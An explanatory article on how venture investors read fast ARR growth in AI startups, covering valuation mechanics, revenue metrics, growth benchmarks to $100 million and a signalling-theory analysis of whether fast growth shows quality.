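# Fast revenue growth as a fundraising signal: how investors judge AI companies that go from zero to $100 million

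## What do investors see when a young company reports its revenue?

Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young private companies in return for shares. Many AI companies that seek it now start their pitch with how fast their revenue is growing. Cursor, an AI coding tool, went from zero to $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) in one year, as Garfinkle reported in *AI revenue comes in hot. But can it stick?* (2025). ARR is the yearly value of current paid subscriptions that the company expects customers to renew. Investors use ARR, and above all its growth, to decide which companies to fund and how much to pay for a share.

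Outsiders usually have little information about a young company beyond the revenue it reports. Unlike listed companies, private startups do not report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter, and venture investors do not always audit a company before they buy into it (Garfinkle, 2025, *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'*).

### How a funding round sets a price

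A startup normally raises money several times. The first outside money often comes in a seed round, before the company has much to sell. Later rounds are named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on), and the sums grow as the company does. In each round, the company issues new shares, and the price investors pay per share sets the company's reported value.

Strebulaev gives an example in *Venture Capital 101. Capitalization table and post-money valuation*. The founders of a company called SoftMet hold 7.5 million shares. An investor pays $10 million for 2.5 million new shares, or $4 each, and now owns 25% of the company's 10 million shares. The post-money valuation is the price per share in the round times all shares, including the new ones, which comes to $40 million. Subtracting the $10 million of new cash gives a pre-money valuation of $30 million.

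SoftMet's $40 million post-money valuation overstates what the company is worth because it prices every share at $4, the price the investor paid for preferred shares. If SoftMet sells cheaply, those preferred shares let the investor take back the $10 million before the founders receive anything. In a $20 million sale, the investor would collect half the proceeds on a 25% stake. The founders' shares lack this protection, so they are worth less. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, estimated the size of this effect for 135 US companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48% above the fair value in their model, and for 14 companies the excess was more than 100%. Companies still announce the post-money figure, and investors divide it by revenue to compare deals, so the resulting multiples are too high as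 well.

Funds accept high prices for some companies because a very small number of investments produce most of their returns. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, studied US startups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and that group produced about half of all gross returns. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, reports that about 6% of investments generated about 60% of returns in records from Horsley Bridge, an investor in hundreds of venture funds. The best funds in those records lost money on a larger share of their investments than the good funds did, but their biggest successes returned more. Among investments that returned more than ten times their cost, the average return was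 almost 70 times cost for the best funds and around 20 times for the good ones.

A fund can lose only what it invests in a company that fails, but the gains it misses by passing on a company like Google have no such limit. Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and by the time it sold in 2005, its stake had returned 320 times that amount.

Even experienced investors are bad at telling these companies apart at the start. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one large and successful venture firm gave to each company when they first invested. The correlation between score and eventual return was 0.1. (The sample holds only companies that the firm chose to fund, so the partners may still have been good at turning away bad ones.)

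This is a large part of why investors provide money in rounds. In the same paper's toy example, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average and nobody should fund it outright. Suppose a test comes out positive one time in ten, and a positive result means a 10% chance of success. After a positive result, the project is worth on average $890 more than it costs, so an investor should pay up to $89 to run the test. A seed round pays for tests of this kind. For a company with a product on sale, early revenue is among the first numerical results.

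### Why profit is no guide in the first years

In standard finance theory, a company is worth the cash it will generate in future, discounted to the present. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, argues in the textbook chapter *Valuing Young or Start-Up Firms* that this applies to startups too, but concedes that their future cash flows are very hard to estimate. Analysts normally base such estimates on a firm's current accounts, its history and the record of similar firms. A one-year-old company selling a new kind of product provides almost no useful information from any of these sources. Its accounts show a loss, which may reflect this year's spending on growth more than what the business would earn at maturity.

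Venture capitalists have a shortcut for valuing young companies, which Damodaran illustrates with an invented software firm. The investor expects the firm to be earning $4 million a year in three years and then to list on the stock market. Listed software firms trade at 25 times earnings, so the firm should be worth $100 million then. An investor who wants a 30% annual return discounts this to about $45.5 million today. Damodaran's slides, *Valuing and Pricing Young and Start-Up Firms*, put typical target returns for the earliest stage at 50 to 70%. At 60%, the same firm would be worth only about $24 million today.

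The $4 million is the less reliable figure because it requires forecasting the profit of a company that has never made one, and such forecasts are mostly wrong. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists, who reported that fewer than 30% of their companies met projections. Among early-stage venture firms, 31% do not forecast cash flows. Most respondents (80%) said the valuations of similar companies were important in deciding what to offer, and only the prospects for an eventual sale or listing ranked higher.

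Investors need a common measure to compare the prices of companies, and profit doesn't work when a company is losing money. Damodaran's slides include the food delivery company DoorDash, which in 2020 had an operating loss of $412 million and an enterprise value (shares plus debt, less cash) of $53.6 billion. Dividing the enterprise value by the loss gives a negative number, which is no use for ranking companies. Dividing it by DoorDash's revenue of $3.6 billion gives 14.9, which an analyst can compare with the same ratio for another firm. A young AI company is in the same position on a smaller scale. Revenue may be the only figure in its accounts that is both positive and informative about demand, so investors have to use revenue growth in place of the history the company lacks.

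The substitution holds only if the firm's margin eventually turns positive. Otherwise, as Damodaran stresses in his chapter, fast growth in a firm that loses money does little except enlarge the losses.

### One customer, three revenue figures

Suppose a customer signs a one-year software contract on 1 October for $1,000 a month, and the seller's financial year ends on 31 December. In December the customer also buys a one-day training course for $500. The seller can report three different, correct figures.

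| Figure at 31 December | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized revenue for the year | Three months at $1,000, plus the course | $3,500 |
| Annualized run rate | December's $1,500 times twelve | $18,000 |
| ARR | The $1,000 subscription times twelve | $12,000 |

Recognized revenue is the revenue a company records under accounting rules once it has delivered the service. If the customer had paid for the whole year in October, the figure would still be $3,500. According to the billing-software vendor Ordway Labs, two boards write the rules, one for the United States and one for international standards, and outside auditors check the result.

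An annualized run rate scales revenue from a short period up to a full year, whether or not that revenue recurs. In the example, it counts a single training course twelve times.

ARR excludes the course, at least under the definition of the SaaS Metrics Standards Board, an industry group. No accounting rule requires companies to follow that definition, and the *Best Practices Guide* to the metric notes that no definition is universally accepted. Some companies also report contracted ARR (CARR), which adds signed contracts that are not yet live. If the customer had signed in December for a February start, the $12,000 would count toward CARR but not ARR.

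A growing company's ARR can be much higher than its recognized revenue, even when it counts both honestly. Suppose a seller adds ten of these $1,000-a-month customers on the first day of every month from January. By December it has 120 customers and ARR of $1.44 million, but its subscription revenue for the year is only $780,000 because most of the customers joined partway through. The gap is wider when growth is faster, so a company that reaches $100 million in ARR within a year of its first sale has recognized much less than $100 million in revenue by then.

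### The ratios that investors add

An ARR multiple is the post-money valuation divided by ARR. *Glean hits $200 million ARR, up from $100 million nine months back* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that Glean, which sells AI search and assistants to businesses, doubled its ARR in nine months. Its most recent valuation at the time was $7.2 billion, which is 36 times the new ARR. But investors set that valuation before Glean announced the $200 million, and the multiple would be 72 if it were based on the earlier $100 million. For companies growing this fast, a multiple means little unless the valuation and the ARR come from the same date.

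To see whether revenue lasts, investors follow a cohort, meaning the customers who started paying in the same period. Suppose the ten January customers from the example above each pay $1,000 a month, or $10,000 in total. A year later, one has left, one has cut its spending to $500, two have doubled theirs to $2,000, and six pay the same as before. Gross revenue retention (GRR) is the share of the original revenue that remains after cancellations and reductions. It leaves out increases, so it can't exceed 100%. Here it is $8,500 of $10,000, or 85%. Net revenue retention (NRR) includes the increases, so it is $10,500 of $10,000, or 105%. A few customers who spend heavily can keep NRR above 100% while many others leave.

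The Standards Board's *Gross Revenue Retention (GRR) Metric Standards Document* (2023) recommends this cohort method in most situations, but notes that it may not help a business with few or no customers who have stayed longer than a year. An AI startup that went from zero to $100 million in twelve months has few or no such customers. It can report monthly retention instead, but monthly rates make retention look better than it is. In the document's example, a seller that keeps 98.5% of its revenue each month keeps 83.4% over a year.

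Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI company includes the cost of running models. In 2020, DoorDash kept $1.86 billion of its $3.6 billion in revenue after these costs, a gross margin of 52%. Its other operating costs were higher than $1.86 billion, so it lost money.

### Why software investors came to trust ARR

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) became a standard figure with software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet. Garfinkle's September 2025 article on creative accounting describes the conventions of that period. A business customer typically paid a yearly price for each user, so the account grew as the customer added users, and few customers cancelled. Founders and investors treated signed contracts, live subscriptions and recognized revenue as separate figures, and 80 to 90% of the value of signed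 contracts typically became ARR.

Under those conditions, ARR was close to a forecast. With GRR of 90%, a company that ends the year with $10 million in ARR can expect $9 million of it to remain a year later, before any new sales. ARR was also slow to build, which seems to have been part of its value. Lily Lyman, a partner at the venture firm Underscore VC, told Garfinkle that ARR used to indicate lasting value because large business contracts were "so hard to get".

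Anna Barber, a partner at the venture firm M13, recalled in the same article that investors widely accepted a set of benchmarks that tied a company's valuation to its revenue and growth rate.

Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that investors had long applied ARR to less predictable businesses, where it fit imperfectly but worked well enough for them to keep using it. It fits AI companies even less well, because many of their customers are still experimenting with short pilots and many pay by usage. Two companies that both report $100 million in ARR can therefore have very different prospects of collecting that revenue next year.

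Investors disagree about how much this should worry them. Lyman considers the revenue real and important, even if it no longer assures lasting value. Rebecca Lynn, managing director of Canvas Ventures, said in Garfinkle's March article that many companies had grown very quickly to about $30 million and then stopped. Both views fit the same revenue chart, since the chart ends on the day the company raises money. How much can an investor learn from fast growth to $100 million alone about what the business will be like some years later?

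## How fast do AI companies reach $100 million?

To judge a company that reaches $100 million in ARR in one year, investors need to know how long other companies take. A common benchmark for software companies comes from Neeraj Agrawal, an investor at Battery Ventures. In *Helping Entrepreneurs “Triple, Triple, Double, Double, Double” to a Billion-Dollar Company* (2015), he described a company that reaches $2 million in ARR in a year or two. Its ARR then triples annually to $6 million and $18 million, and doubles annually to $36 million, $72 million and $144 million. It passes $100 million roughly six years after it starts selling. Agrawal's seven examples were all listed companies, including Salesforce and Zendesk, so even this slower path is based on unusually successful firms.

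Bessemer Venture Partners, a large investor in cloud software (programs that customers use over the internet), has measured the same growth among companies in the Cloud 100, a yearly ranking of top private cloud companies. *The Centaur Report* (Dholakia, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) put their average time from founding to $100 million at eight years. Bessemer's more recent figure for leading cloud companies is about seven years. *Scaling to $100 Million* (D'Onofrio and Ding, 2021) found that growth slowed along the way. In Bessemer's own portfolio, yearly growth averaged nearly 200% among companies with $1 million to $10 million in ARR, and about 60% among those above $50 million.

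### The new benchmarks

In 2025 Bessemer reported faster growth. In *The State of AI 2025*, Bennett, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied 20 fast-growing AI startups from inside and outside Bessemer's portfolio and sorted them into two groups. Ten "supernovas" averaged about $40 million in ARR in their first year of selling and $125 million in their second. The "shooting stars" averaged about $3 million in their first year. In *State of AI*, slides on the same study, Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues (2025) put the shooting stars' ARR over the next three years at $12 million, $40 million and $103 million.

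The sample has only ten companies, including Cursor, so a single company can shift the average a lot. If Bessemer counted Cursor's first year at the reported $100 million, the other nine supernovas averaged about $33 million.

Growth figures for the shooting stars' later years are also uncertain. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and Bessemer published its study in mid-2025, so any company with four full years of revenue had started selling before ChatGPT's release. Bessemer proposes "quadruple, quadruple, triple, triple, triple" as the successor to Agrawal's rule, but concedes that it doesn't yet have five years of data. On average, the shooting stars' revenue grew by a factor of 4, then 3.3, then 2.6, which is already slower than the proposed rule.

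*What “Working” Means in the Era of AI Apps* (Moore and Andrusko, 2025) covers a wider group of AI companies, those that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had spent significant time with. The median company selling to businesses passed $2 million in ARR in its first year, and the median consumer company reached $4.2 million. Moore and Andrusko write that before generative AI, $1 million in the first twelve months was a common benchmark for the best startups selling to businesses.

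ICONIQ, which invests in larger private companies, compared how long companies took to reach $100 million in revenue. Companies built around AI took four to eight quarters, while the top quarter of traditional software companies took 18 to 20, according to *ICONIQ's State of Software in 2025* (2025), a summary by the trade publication SaaStr. Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, fits the range for AI companies. It announced $100 million after seven quarters, according to *How does the market value an AI harness?* (2026) by the investor Tunguz.

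The payments company Stripe processes its customers' sales, so it does not have to ask founders about them. In the announcement of its annual letter for 2025, Stripe reported that businesses that joined that year grew around 50% faster than those that joined in 2024, and that the number reaching $10 million in ARR within three months of launch doubled. It did not give that number there, and its customers include many businesses outside AI.

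Estimates of how many AI companies have passed $100 million depend on what counts as a company. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least 50 AI products above $100 million in ARR and at least 10 above $1 billion. By February 2026, Sapphire Ventures' *2026 Software x AI* (2026) counted more than eighty "companies, or incumbent products" that had publicly disclosed passing $100 million, many in under two years. SaaStr's *Top 10 Learnings from Sapphire Ventures' 2026 Software x AI Report* (2026) calls these "AI-native companies", but its examples include GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product, and Palantir, founded in 2003. The number of startups that went from zero to $100 million in the AI boom is therefore lower than Sapphire's count, but none of these sources gives it.

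### What speeds up the ramp

On Agrawal's path, the company couldn't grow much faster than its sales team, and finding and training salespeople took time. The founders closed the first 30 to 60 contracts themselves, at $30,000 to $80,000 each. By $18 million in ARR the company had 10 to 20 sales representatives, perhaps half of them fully productive, and by $36 million it had 20 to 30.

This limit doesn't apply to a product that customers can buy online without speaking to anyone. At $20 a month, $100 million in ARR takes about 417,000 subscribers, which no sales team could sign up one by one in a year. SaaStr reports that Cursor had about 19 employees when it reached $100 million, and that Perplexity, an AI search company, won 5,000 customers with five people in sales.

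Selling online also lets a startup reach customers in many countries from the first day. Agrawal's companies typically started selling in Europe on the way to $36 million, and Agrawal advised founders to succeed there before entering another region. Stripe observes that nearly every well-known AI product, including Cursor and the app builders Lovable and Replit, launched worldwide by default. Startups have also begun charging earlier. Stripe found that 20% of companies that incorporated through its Atlas service charged a first customer within 30 days in 2025, up from 8% in 2020.

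Corporate buyers have set aside money for AI. Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) estimates, from a survey of about 500 US decision-makers and a market model, that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024. Tunguz attributes part of the growth to boards and managers who insist on adopting AI, so their companies try several suppliers at once and buy quickly. He asks whether customers will cancel when this period ends.

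Menlo's estimate suggests that fast growth is a weaker sign of quality than it appears. Spending rose 3.2 times in one year, so a supplier that only kept its market share more than tripled its revenue. Under Agrawal's rule, the best companies tripled theirs. Bessemer's supernovas grew about as fast as Menlo's market between their first and second years (3.1 times), although the years do not line up exactly. Market growth is a harder explanation to apply to their first year, because a company that starts from zero has no market share to keep.

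Some companies reach $100 million with very few customers. Tunguz points out that an AI product can do work that a customer would otherwise pay employees to do, so the seller can ask for much larger contracts from the start. Ten customers paying $10 million each are enough. Mercor, which supplies human experts to help train AI models, depends on large customers like these, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Selling to a few large buyers can raise revenue very quickly, but the company can lose a large part of that revenue if any one of them leaves or cuts its spending.

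A third of the consumer companies in Moore and Andrusko's sample had raised significant funding to train their own models, and many saw revenue jump after a new model came out and then flatten until the next one. An investor who meets such a company just after a release sees faster growth than the company sustains between releases.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Published times to $100 million are hard to compare because they cover different kinds of companies and are measured from different starting points.

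| Benchmark | Who is in it | Clock starts | Time to $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal's rule | Illustrated with seven successful listed companies | Start of sales | About 6 years |
| Bessemer's *The Cloud 100 Benchmarks Report 2025* (2025), all companies | A ranking of top private cloud companies | Founding | 7.5 years |
| The same list, AI companies only | The 22 companies in its AI category | Founding | 5.7 years |
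| Bennett and colleagues, shooting stars | Startups that Bessemer chose for fast growth | First year of sales | About 4 years |
| Bennett and colleagues, supernovas | Ten startups that Bessemer chose for fast growth | First year of sales | About 1.5 years |

Bessemer's chart of the new growth curves compares the supernovas' 1.5 years with seven years for top cloud companies. If the seven years are counted from founding, as the average in the 2022 report was, the comparison counts extra years when the older companies were still building a product. That early period can be long. In McKinsey's *From start-up to centaur*, highly successful companies took more than five years to reach $10 million in ARR, then only about four more to pass $100 million.

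When Bessemer uses the same measure for all companies on the Cloud 100 list, the gap shrinks to less than two years, with 5.7 years for the AI companies and 7.5 for the whole list. But some of those AI companies are much older than the current boom, which weakens the comparison. The fairest available comparison is probably between benchmarks that start with sales. On those, the time to $100 million falls from about six years under Agrawal's rule to four for the shooting stars and 1.5 for the supernovas, which is still a very large change.

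Part of that change comes from how young the market is. A company that began selling in January 2023 and reached $100 million by the middle of 2025 took at most two and a half years. A competitor that started at the same time but needs six years can't enter the average until 2029. Among older cloud companies, the slow ones have had time to reach $100 million, so the average is longer even if the two generations grow equally fast.

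An average time to $100 million also leaves out failures. It covers only companies that reached that mark (or that the publisher expects to), so it doesn't show how likely a startup is to reach it. Suppose 1,000 AI startups begin selling in the same month and ten of them reach $100 million after eighteen months. The average time is eighteen months, whatever happens to the other 990. D'Onofrio and Ding acknowledge this kind of selection in the older data, noting that the companies in their highest revenue bands are the most successful ones and that Bessemer's portfolio is "not a random sample" of private companies. The a16z medians have a milder form of the same problem. They describe a middle company, but only among those that a leading venture firm thought worth its time, and Moore and Andrusko compare that company with what used to be the best.

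Most of the publishers also make money from the growth they report. Bessemer had put more than $1 billion into AI startups by 2025, and Menlo invests in Anthropic, whose models are among the products it counts. ICONIQ's sample includes companies it owns shares in. In a disclaimer, a16z states that it has not independently verified information from sources such as its portfolio companies. Figures like these can help an investor justify the prices it has paid, and founders also use them in pitches to investors. D'Onofrio and Ding offered founders templates of Bessemer's benchmarks for their next fundraising presentation. Peter Walker, who runs research at the equity-management company Carta, described the effect in *7 Years to 100M ARR Used to Be Gold Now Its Bronze* (2025), writing that a pace that was recently the gold standard now looks like third place.

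These interests make Bessemer's cautions more believable than its enthusiasm. Bennett and colleagues warn that the supernovas' revenue may be fragile and their gross margins thin, and they recommend the shooting stars as the model for founders. Stripe's payment records, which do not depend on which startups a venture firm chose to study, also support the general speed-up. The size of the speed-up for companies outside these samples is much less certain.

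### The typical AI company

Growth is much slower in broader surveys. High Alpha's *Startup Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers more than 500 startups, and only 3% of them, or about 15 companies, had more than $50 million in ARR. The median company with AI at the core of its product grew 100% a year in every revenue band up to $20 million. Median growth was 20 to 45% for companies where AI was only a supporting feature.

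Growth of 100% a year is fast by ordinary standards, but at that rate a company needs more than five and a half years to go from $2 million to $100 million. A company that follows Agrawal's 2015 rule for building a billion-dollar company gets there in about four and a half. The median AI company in this survey is therefore growing more slowly than the rule requires, and High Alpha's 100% figure only covers growth up to $20 million, well before growth has usually slowed.

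High Alpha gives more prominence to a comparison by founding date. Among companies with $5 million to $20 million in ARR, those founded in 2022 or later grew at a median of 250%, against 30% for older ones. Much of this gap could come from the grouping. A company founded in 2022 or later can only be in this revenue band by 2026 if it grew quickly, and slower companies of the same age are still in lower bands. An older company can be in the same band after ten years of modest growth. A survey of more than 3,400 startup leaders by AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, which sells computing to startups, has the same problem. AI-native startups in the survey reported average growth of 156%, against 65% for startups overall, but AWS defines AI-native startups as less than five years old.

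Even strong companies mostly grow far more slowly than the record holders. In ICONIQ's January 2026 survey of more than 150 business software and AI companies, top-quarter growth was 111% a year, slightly more than doubling, for companies below $50 million in ARR and 91% for those between $50 million and $100 million (SaaStr, 2026). By comparison, Cursor's reported first-year revenue was about 50 times the a16z median for a business product.

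The record holders also need unusually few staff. Bessemer's supernovas had $1.13 million in ARR per employee, which Bennett and colleagues put at four to five times a typical software benchmark. The shooting stars had $164,000. Emergence's *Beyond Benchmarks 2026* (2026) uses operating data from thousands of companies, collected with Carta and four other data firms. In that data, however, companies that do not sell AI still generate more revenue per employee in every segment than those that do.

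## Why would fast growth tell an investor anything?

An investor has to decide on a startup before anyone knows whether the business will last, much as employers have to hire people whose abilities they can't yet judge. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, modelled how education can help employers choose even if students learn nothing useful, and suggested that the same reasoning applies to other markets, including loans. The model also helps explain when an investor can learn something from fast revenue growth.

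### How a signal separates strong from weak

In Spence's main example, a weak applicant is worth 1 to the employer and a strong one 2. A unit of education costs a weak applicant 1 and a strong applicant 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

Suppose the employer requires 1.5 units of education. A weak applicant who meets the requirement has 0.5 left after paying for it, less than the 1 that uneducated applicants get, while a strong applicant has 1.25 left. Only strong applicants therefore get the education, so the employer can tell the two groups apart. This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units, but a higher requirement within that range costs strong applicants more without sorting the groups any better.

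The sorting works only because education costs weak applicants more. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. The sorting also fails if the requirement is too easy. Suppose half the applicants are weak and the employer asks for only 0.4 units of education. Both groups then meet the requirement, so the employer learns nothing from it and pays everyone the average value of 1.5. Applicants still can't skip the education, because the employer assumes anyone without it is weak and pays them 1. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist even when it conveys no information.

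### What paying customers add to a pitch

A pitch does badly on Spence's condition because a weak company can present a huge market and a confident forecast about as easily as a strong one. Revenue does better, because customers have to spend their own money and many of them try the product first. A company with a poor product has to approach more buyers, charge them less and replace the ones who leave, so it normally needs more time and money to reach the same revenue.

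Suppose a strong company has to spend $50 million to reach $100 million in ARR, and a weak one has to spend $200 million. If reaching that mark is worth $100 million to the founders in better funding terms, only the strong company will try. If investors value growth so highly that the mark is worth $300 million, both companies will try, and investors can no longer use it to tell them apart. Paying more for growth therefore makes it a weaker signal. Investors can respond by asking for even faster growth, which may partly explain why the benchmarks have risen.

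Fast growth also suggests that many customers had an unmet need. But in a market growing as fast as Menlo Ventures estimated, an investor should compare a startup's growth with its competitors' before crediting the product.

Even an unreliable signal can be worth following when a few investments produce most of the returns. Suppose 1% of startups return 50 times the money invested and the rest return nothing, but among fast growers 5% succeed. A $10 million investment in a startup picked at random returns $5 million on average, and the same investment in a fast grower returns $25 million. The signal is wrong 19 times out of 20, but an investor who follows it still makes money on average. The advantage disappears if other investors follow the signal too and drive the share price up fivefold, because $10 million then buys a fifth of the stake and returns $5 million on average.

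Aydin Senkut, founder of the venture firm Felicis Ventures, said in Garfinkle's *AI startup valuations are doubling and tripling within months* (2025) that investors who choose the wrong sector or arrive too late may lose their returns entirely. The value of AI companies is concentrated. *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that 9% of the companies on Bessemer's new list of the top 100 private AI companies account for 55% of its value. But the AI labs on the list, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also account for about 55%, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary startups on the way to $100 million.

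### When weak companies can grow too

In Spence's model, applicants pay for their own education, whereas a startup can pay for its growth with investors' money. Suppose a weak company buys access to an AI model for $2 and resells it for $1. It will find customers quickly, and at $100 million in annual revenue it will lose $100 million a year. If investors value it at 30 times revenue, or $3 billion, it can cover a year's loss by selling a little over 3% of its shares. The founders give up little compared with what they gain, however poor the product is. An investor can still detect this kind of growth by comparing it with the money the company spent to get it.

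Curiosity has a similar effect. Buyers trying out many AI products don't yet know which are good, so a weak seller can win a trial almost as easily as a strong one. The difference appears only when customers decide whether to stay. One venture capitalist complained to Garfinkle about "vibe revenue" from startups that use a product temporarily.

Fast growth also becomes a less reliable signal once founders know that investors are looking for it. One investor told Garfinkle that founders feel great pressure to match the fastest climbs to $100 million. Another partly blamed startup accelerators, programmes that train founders and prepare them to raise money. This investor said that founders who have spent ten weeks at Y Combinator, the best-known accelerator, think it reasonable to annualize whatever they have in week nine. (Y Combinator did not respond to Garfinkle's request for comment.) Founders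 who count more generously can report higher ARR without selling anything more, and those at weak companies can do this as easily as those at strong ones.

The economist Anton Korinek suggested to Garfinkle that investors can be eager to invest before they have seen the evidence. He said investors with a lot of money to place in AI are in effect telling founders, "please give me more ARR, and I'll give you a higher valuation". If he is right, some investors use ARR to justify a decision they have mostly made already.

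### The loop between funding and revenue

Spence's model contains a feedback loop. Employers' beliefs determine wages, wages determine how much education people get, and the performance of those hired then confirms or corrects the beliefs. Spence calls beliefs that survive this process self-confirming. Such beliefs can survive partly because an employer that never hires a certain kind of applicant never learns how those applicants would have done.

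The venture version has an extra step, because investment changes the company. A startup publishes a high ARR figure, and investors offer it money. Skilled people become more willing to join, and buyers worry less that it will go out of business. The company spends the money on its product and sales, revenue rises, and it publishes a higher figure.

There is good experimental evidence for one link in this loop, between a startup's investors and its recruiting. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues) analyses an experiment on AngelList Talent, a website for startup jobs. The site randomly chose which job seekers saw that a startup had a top-tier investor, that it had raised money recently, or both. The same startup attracted significantly more interest when job seekers knew about the top-tier investor, and the effect was larger for startups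 at an earlier stage. News of recent funding had no effect. So who invests seems to matter for recruiting, while announcing a round may not help. The experiment didn't test whether a published revenue figure attracts staff, or whether the extra interest later raised revenue.

Funding can also hold back competitors. Max Altman of Saga Ventures told Garfinkle that some AI startups raise rounds in quick succession so that the best funds back them instead of their rivals. Many AI startups also sell to other startups, so some of the money invested in one becomes revenue for another. If a startup raises $20 million from a fund and spends $1 million a year on another startup's software, the second startup's ARR rises by $1 million.

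There are two ways to read this loop. Suppose companies A and B are equally good, but A happens to have a better quarter and investors give it $200 million. Two years later, A has better engineers, a better product and ten times B's revenue. On one reading, the signal has become accurate, since A is now the stronger company, and investors who followed its growth did well.

On the other reading, the investors' reasoning was circular. A's good quarter contained no information about its product, and B would have won with the same money. So A's success isn't evidence that early growth is a sign of a good company, but investors will probably treat it as evidence because they never see what B would have done.

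Both readings can be right about the same company. They differ most in what they predict once funding stops. Customers should stay if the money paid for a better product, but revenue should fall if it mainly paid for low prices or if the customers themselves depended on venture money.

The timing of funding gives a rough check on how much of a company's growth investors could have caused. Lovable, the app builder, raised $15 million in February 2025 and $200 million by July, according to Garfinkle. It reached $100 million in ARR that summer. The $200 million came too late to explain much of that growth, so customers seem to have started paying before most of the capital arrived. That money could still have shaped Lovable's later growth.

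### Do investors choose winners early?

Some investors openly describe this as a strategy. *Kingmaking Is How VCs Try to Buy Winners*, by Calhoun, who writes for the venture firm Redbud VC, uses "kingmaking" for backing a company early with enough money to make it the leader of its category before the market has decided. Calhoun accepts that some fields, such as defence or the most advanced AI models, need large sums from the start, but argues that investors more often use the money to subsidize growth and make the company's victory look inevitable. In Calhoun's account, the capital creates a signal that shapes what people believe about the company, and those beliefs drive how they behave.

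Recent funding fits the description. Garfinkle counted well over a dozen startups that raised at least two rounds in 2025 at rising valuations. Cursor's valuation rose from $2.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $29.3 billion in November 2025. Mercor, which supplies experts for AI training, went from $2 billion to $10 billion between February and October 2025. Gimlet Labs, a younger AI startup, raised $300 million at a valuation of about $3 billion, 16 times its previous recorded one, according to The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy*. Ben Braverman, Altman's partner at Saga, told Garfinkle that venture firms seem to have decided to put most of their money into "a few brand names we really trust".

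Figures for the whole market are consistent with this. Fortune (2026) reports that US venture investment in the first quarter of 2026 was 190% higher than a year earlier, while the number of deals fell by 26%. The average deal was therefore nearly four times as large. But giant rounds for the leading AI labs explain much of this increase, and Fortune describes funding for smaller rounds as still robust.

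These figures don't prove that investors create the winners. Cursor's revenue was also growing very quickly, and a company that is already winning will attract repeated investment. Heavy early backing doesn't guarantee success either. In the boom of 2021, the grocery delivery app Jokr, the NFT marketplace OpenSea and the telehealth company Cerebral each raised at least two rounds within twelve months, and all three have since struggled. The security company Wiz also raised that quickly and succeeded. Tom Biegala of Bison Ventures told Garfinkle that companies in 2021 often raised again without real commercial progress, but Biegala does not see that pattern today.

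### How much weight do investors give to growth?

Venture capitalists say they care most about people. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 47% of venture firms named the management team as the most important factor in choosing an investment. Another 37% named something about the business (its model, product, market or industry). The answers depend on the stage at which a firm invests.

| Most important factor | Early-stage investors | Late-stage investors |
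|---|---|---|
| Management team | 53% | 39% |
| Business model | 7% | 19% |
| Product | 12% | 8% |
| Market | 7% | 11% |
| Industry | 6% | 4% |

Late-stage investors chose one of the four business factors slightly more often than the team (42% against 39%), which makes sense because an older company has more of a record to examine. But the results didn't include revenue growth as a factor, so the survey can't show how much it counts. An investor impressed by a startup's sales could have credited the team, the product or the market.

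Growth also helps investors decide which companies to look at more closely. The firms in the survey considered about 100 companies for every one they funded, met the management of 28 and formally investigated about five. An investor can compare 100 growth rates in an afternoon, while a formal investigation takes an average of 118 hours.

Experiments give a better idea of what investors act on, but their results conflict. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014) used nearly 17,000 emails about startups sent to 4,500 active early-stage investors, and randomly varied which facts each email contained. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founding team, but not to information about the company's traction (its early progress with customers) or its existing lead investors. Only the least experienced investors responded to all three. This is strong evidence against the idea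 that growth drives funding at the very beginning. It is weak evidence about companies near $100 million in revenue, because the startups in the experiment were much younger and had far less progress to report.

*Private equity investment criteria* (Block, Fisch and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite order. In a conjoint experiment, 749 private equity investors chose between invented companies so that the researchers could work out how much each feature mattered. Revenue growth mattered most, followed by the value of the product or service, the management team's track record and profitability. The sample included family offices and buyout funds, but venture funds gave growth more weight than other investors did. Venture funds also paid more attention to who had already invested, which is one of the habits that would keep the funding loop going. The participants weren't investing real money,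 so the ranking is probably less reliable than evidence from actual investments.

Other studies compare companies' accounts with the prices investors paid. *The value relevance of financial statements in the venture capital market* (Hand, 2005) found that US biotechnology firms' accounts were closely related to their private valuations. The relation generally became stronger as firms matured, while information from outside the accounts became less important. In Germany, *The Relevance of Financial versus Non-Financial Information* (2012) used investors' internal documents from more than 200 funding rounds. It found that figures from the accounts explained valuations about as well as nonfinancial facts such as the team's experience or the number of patents.

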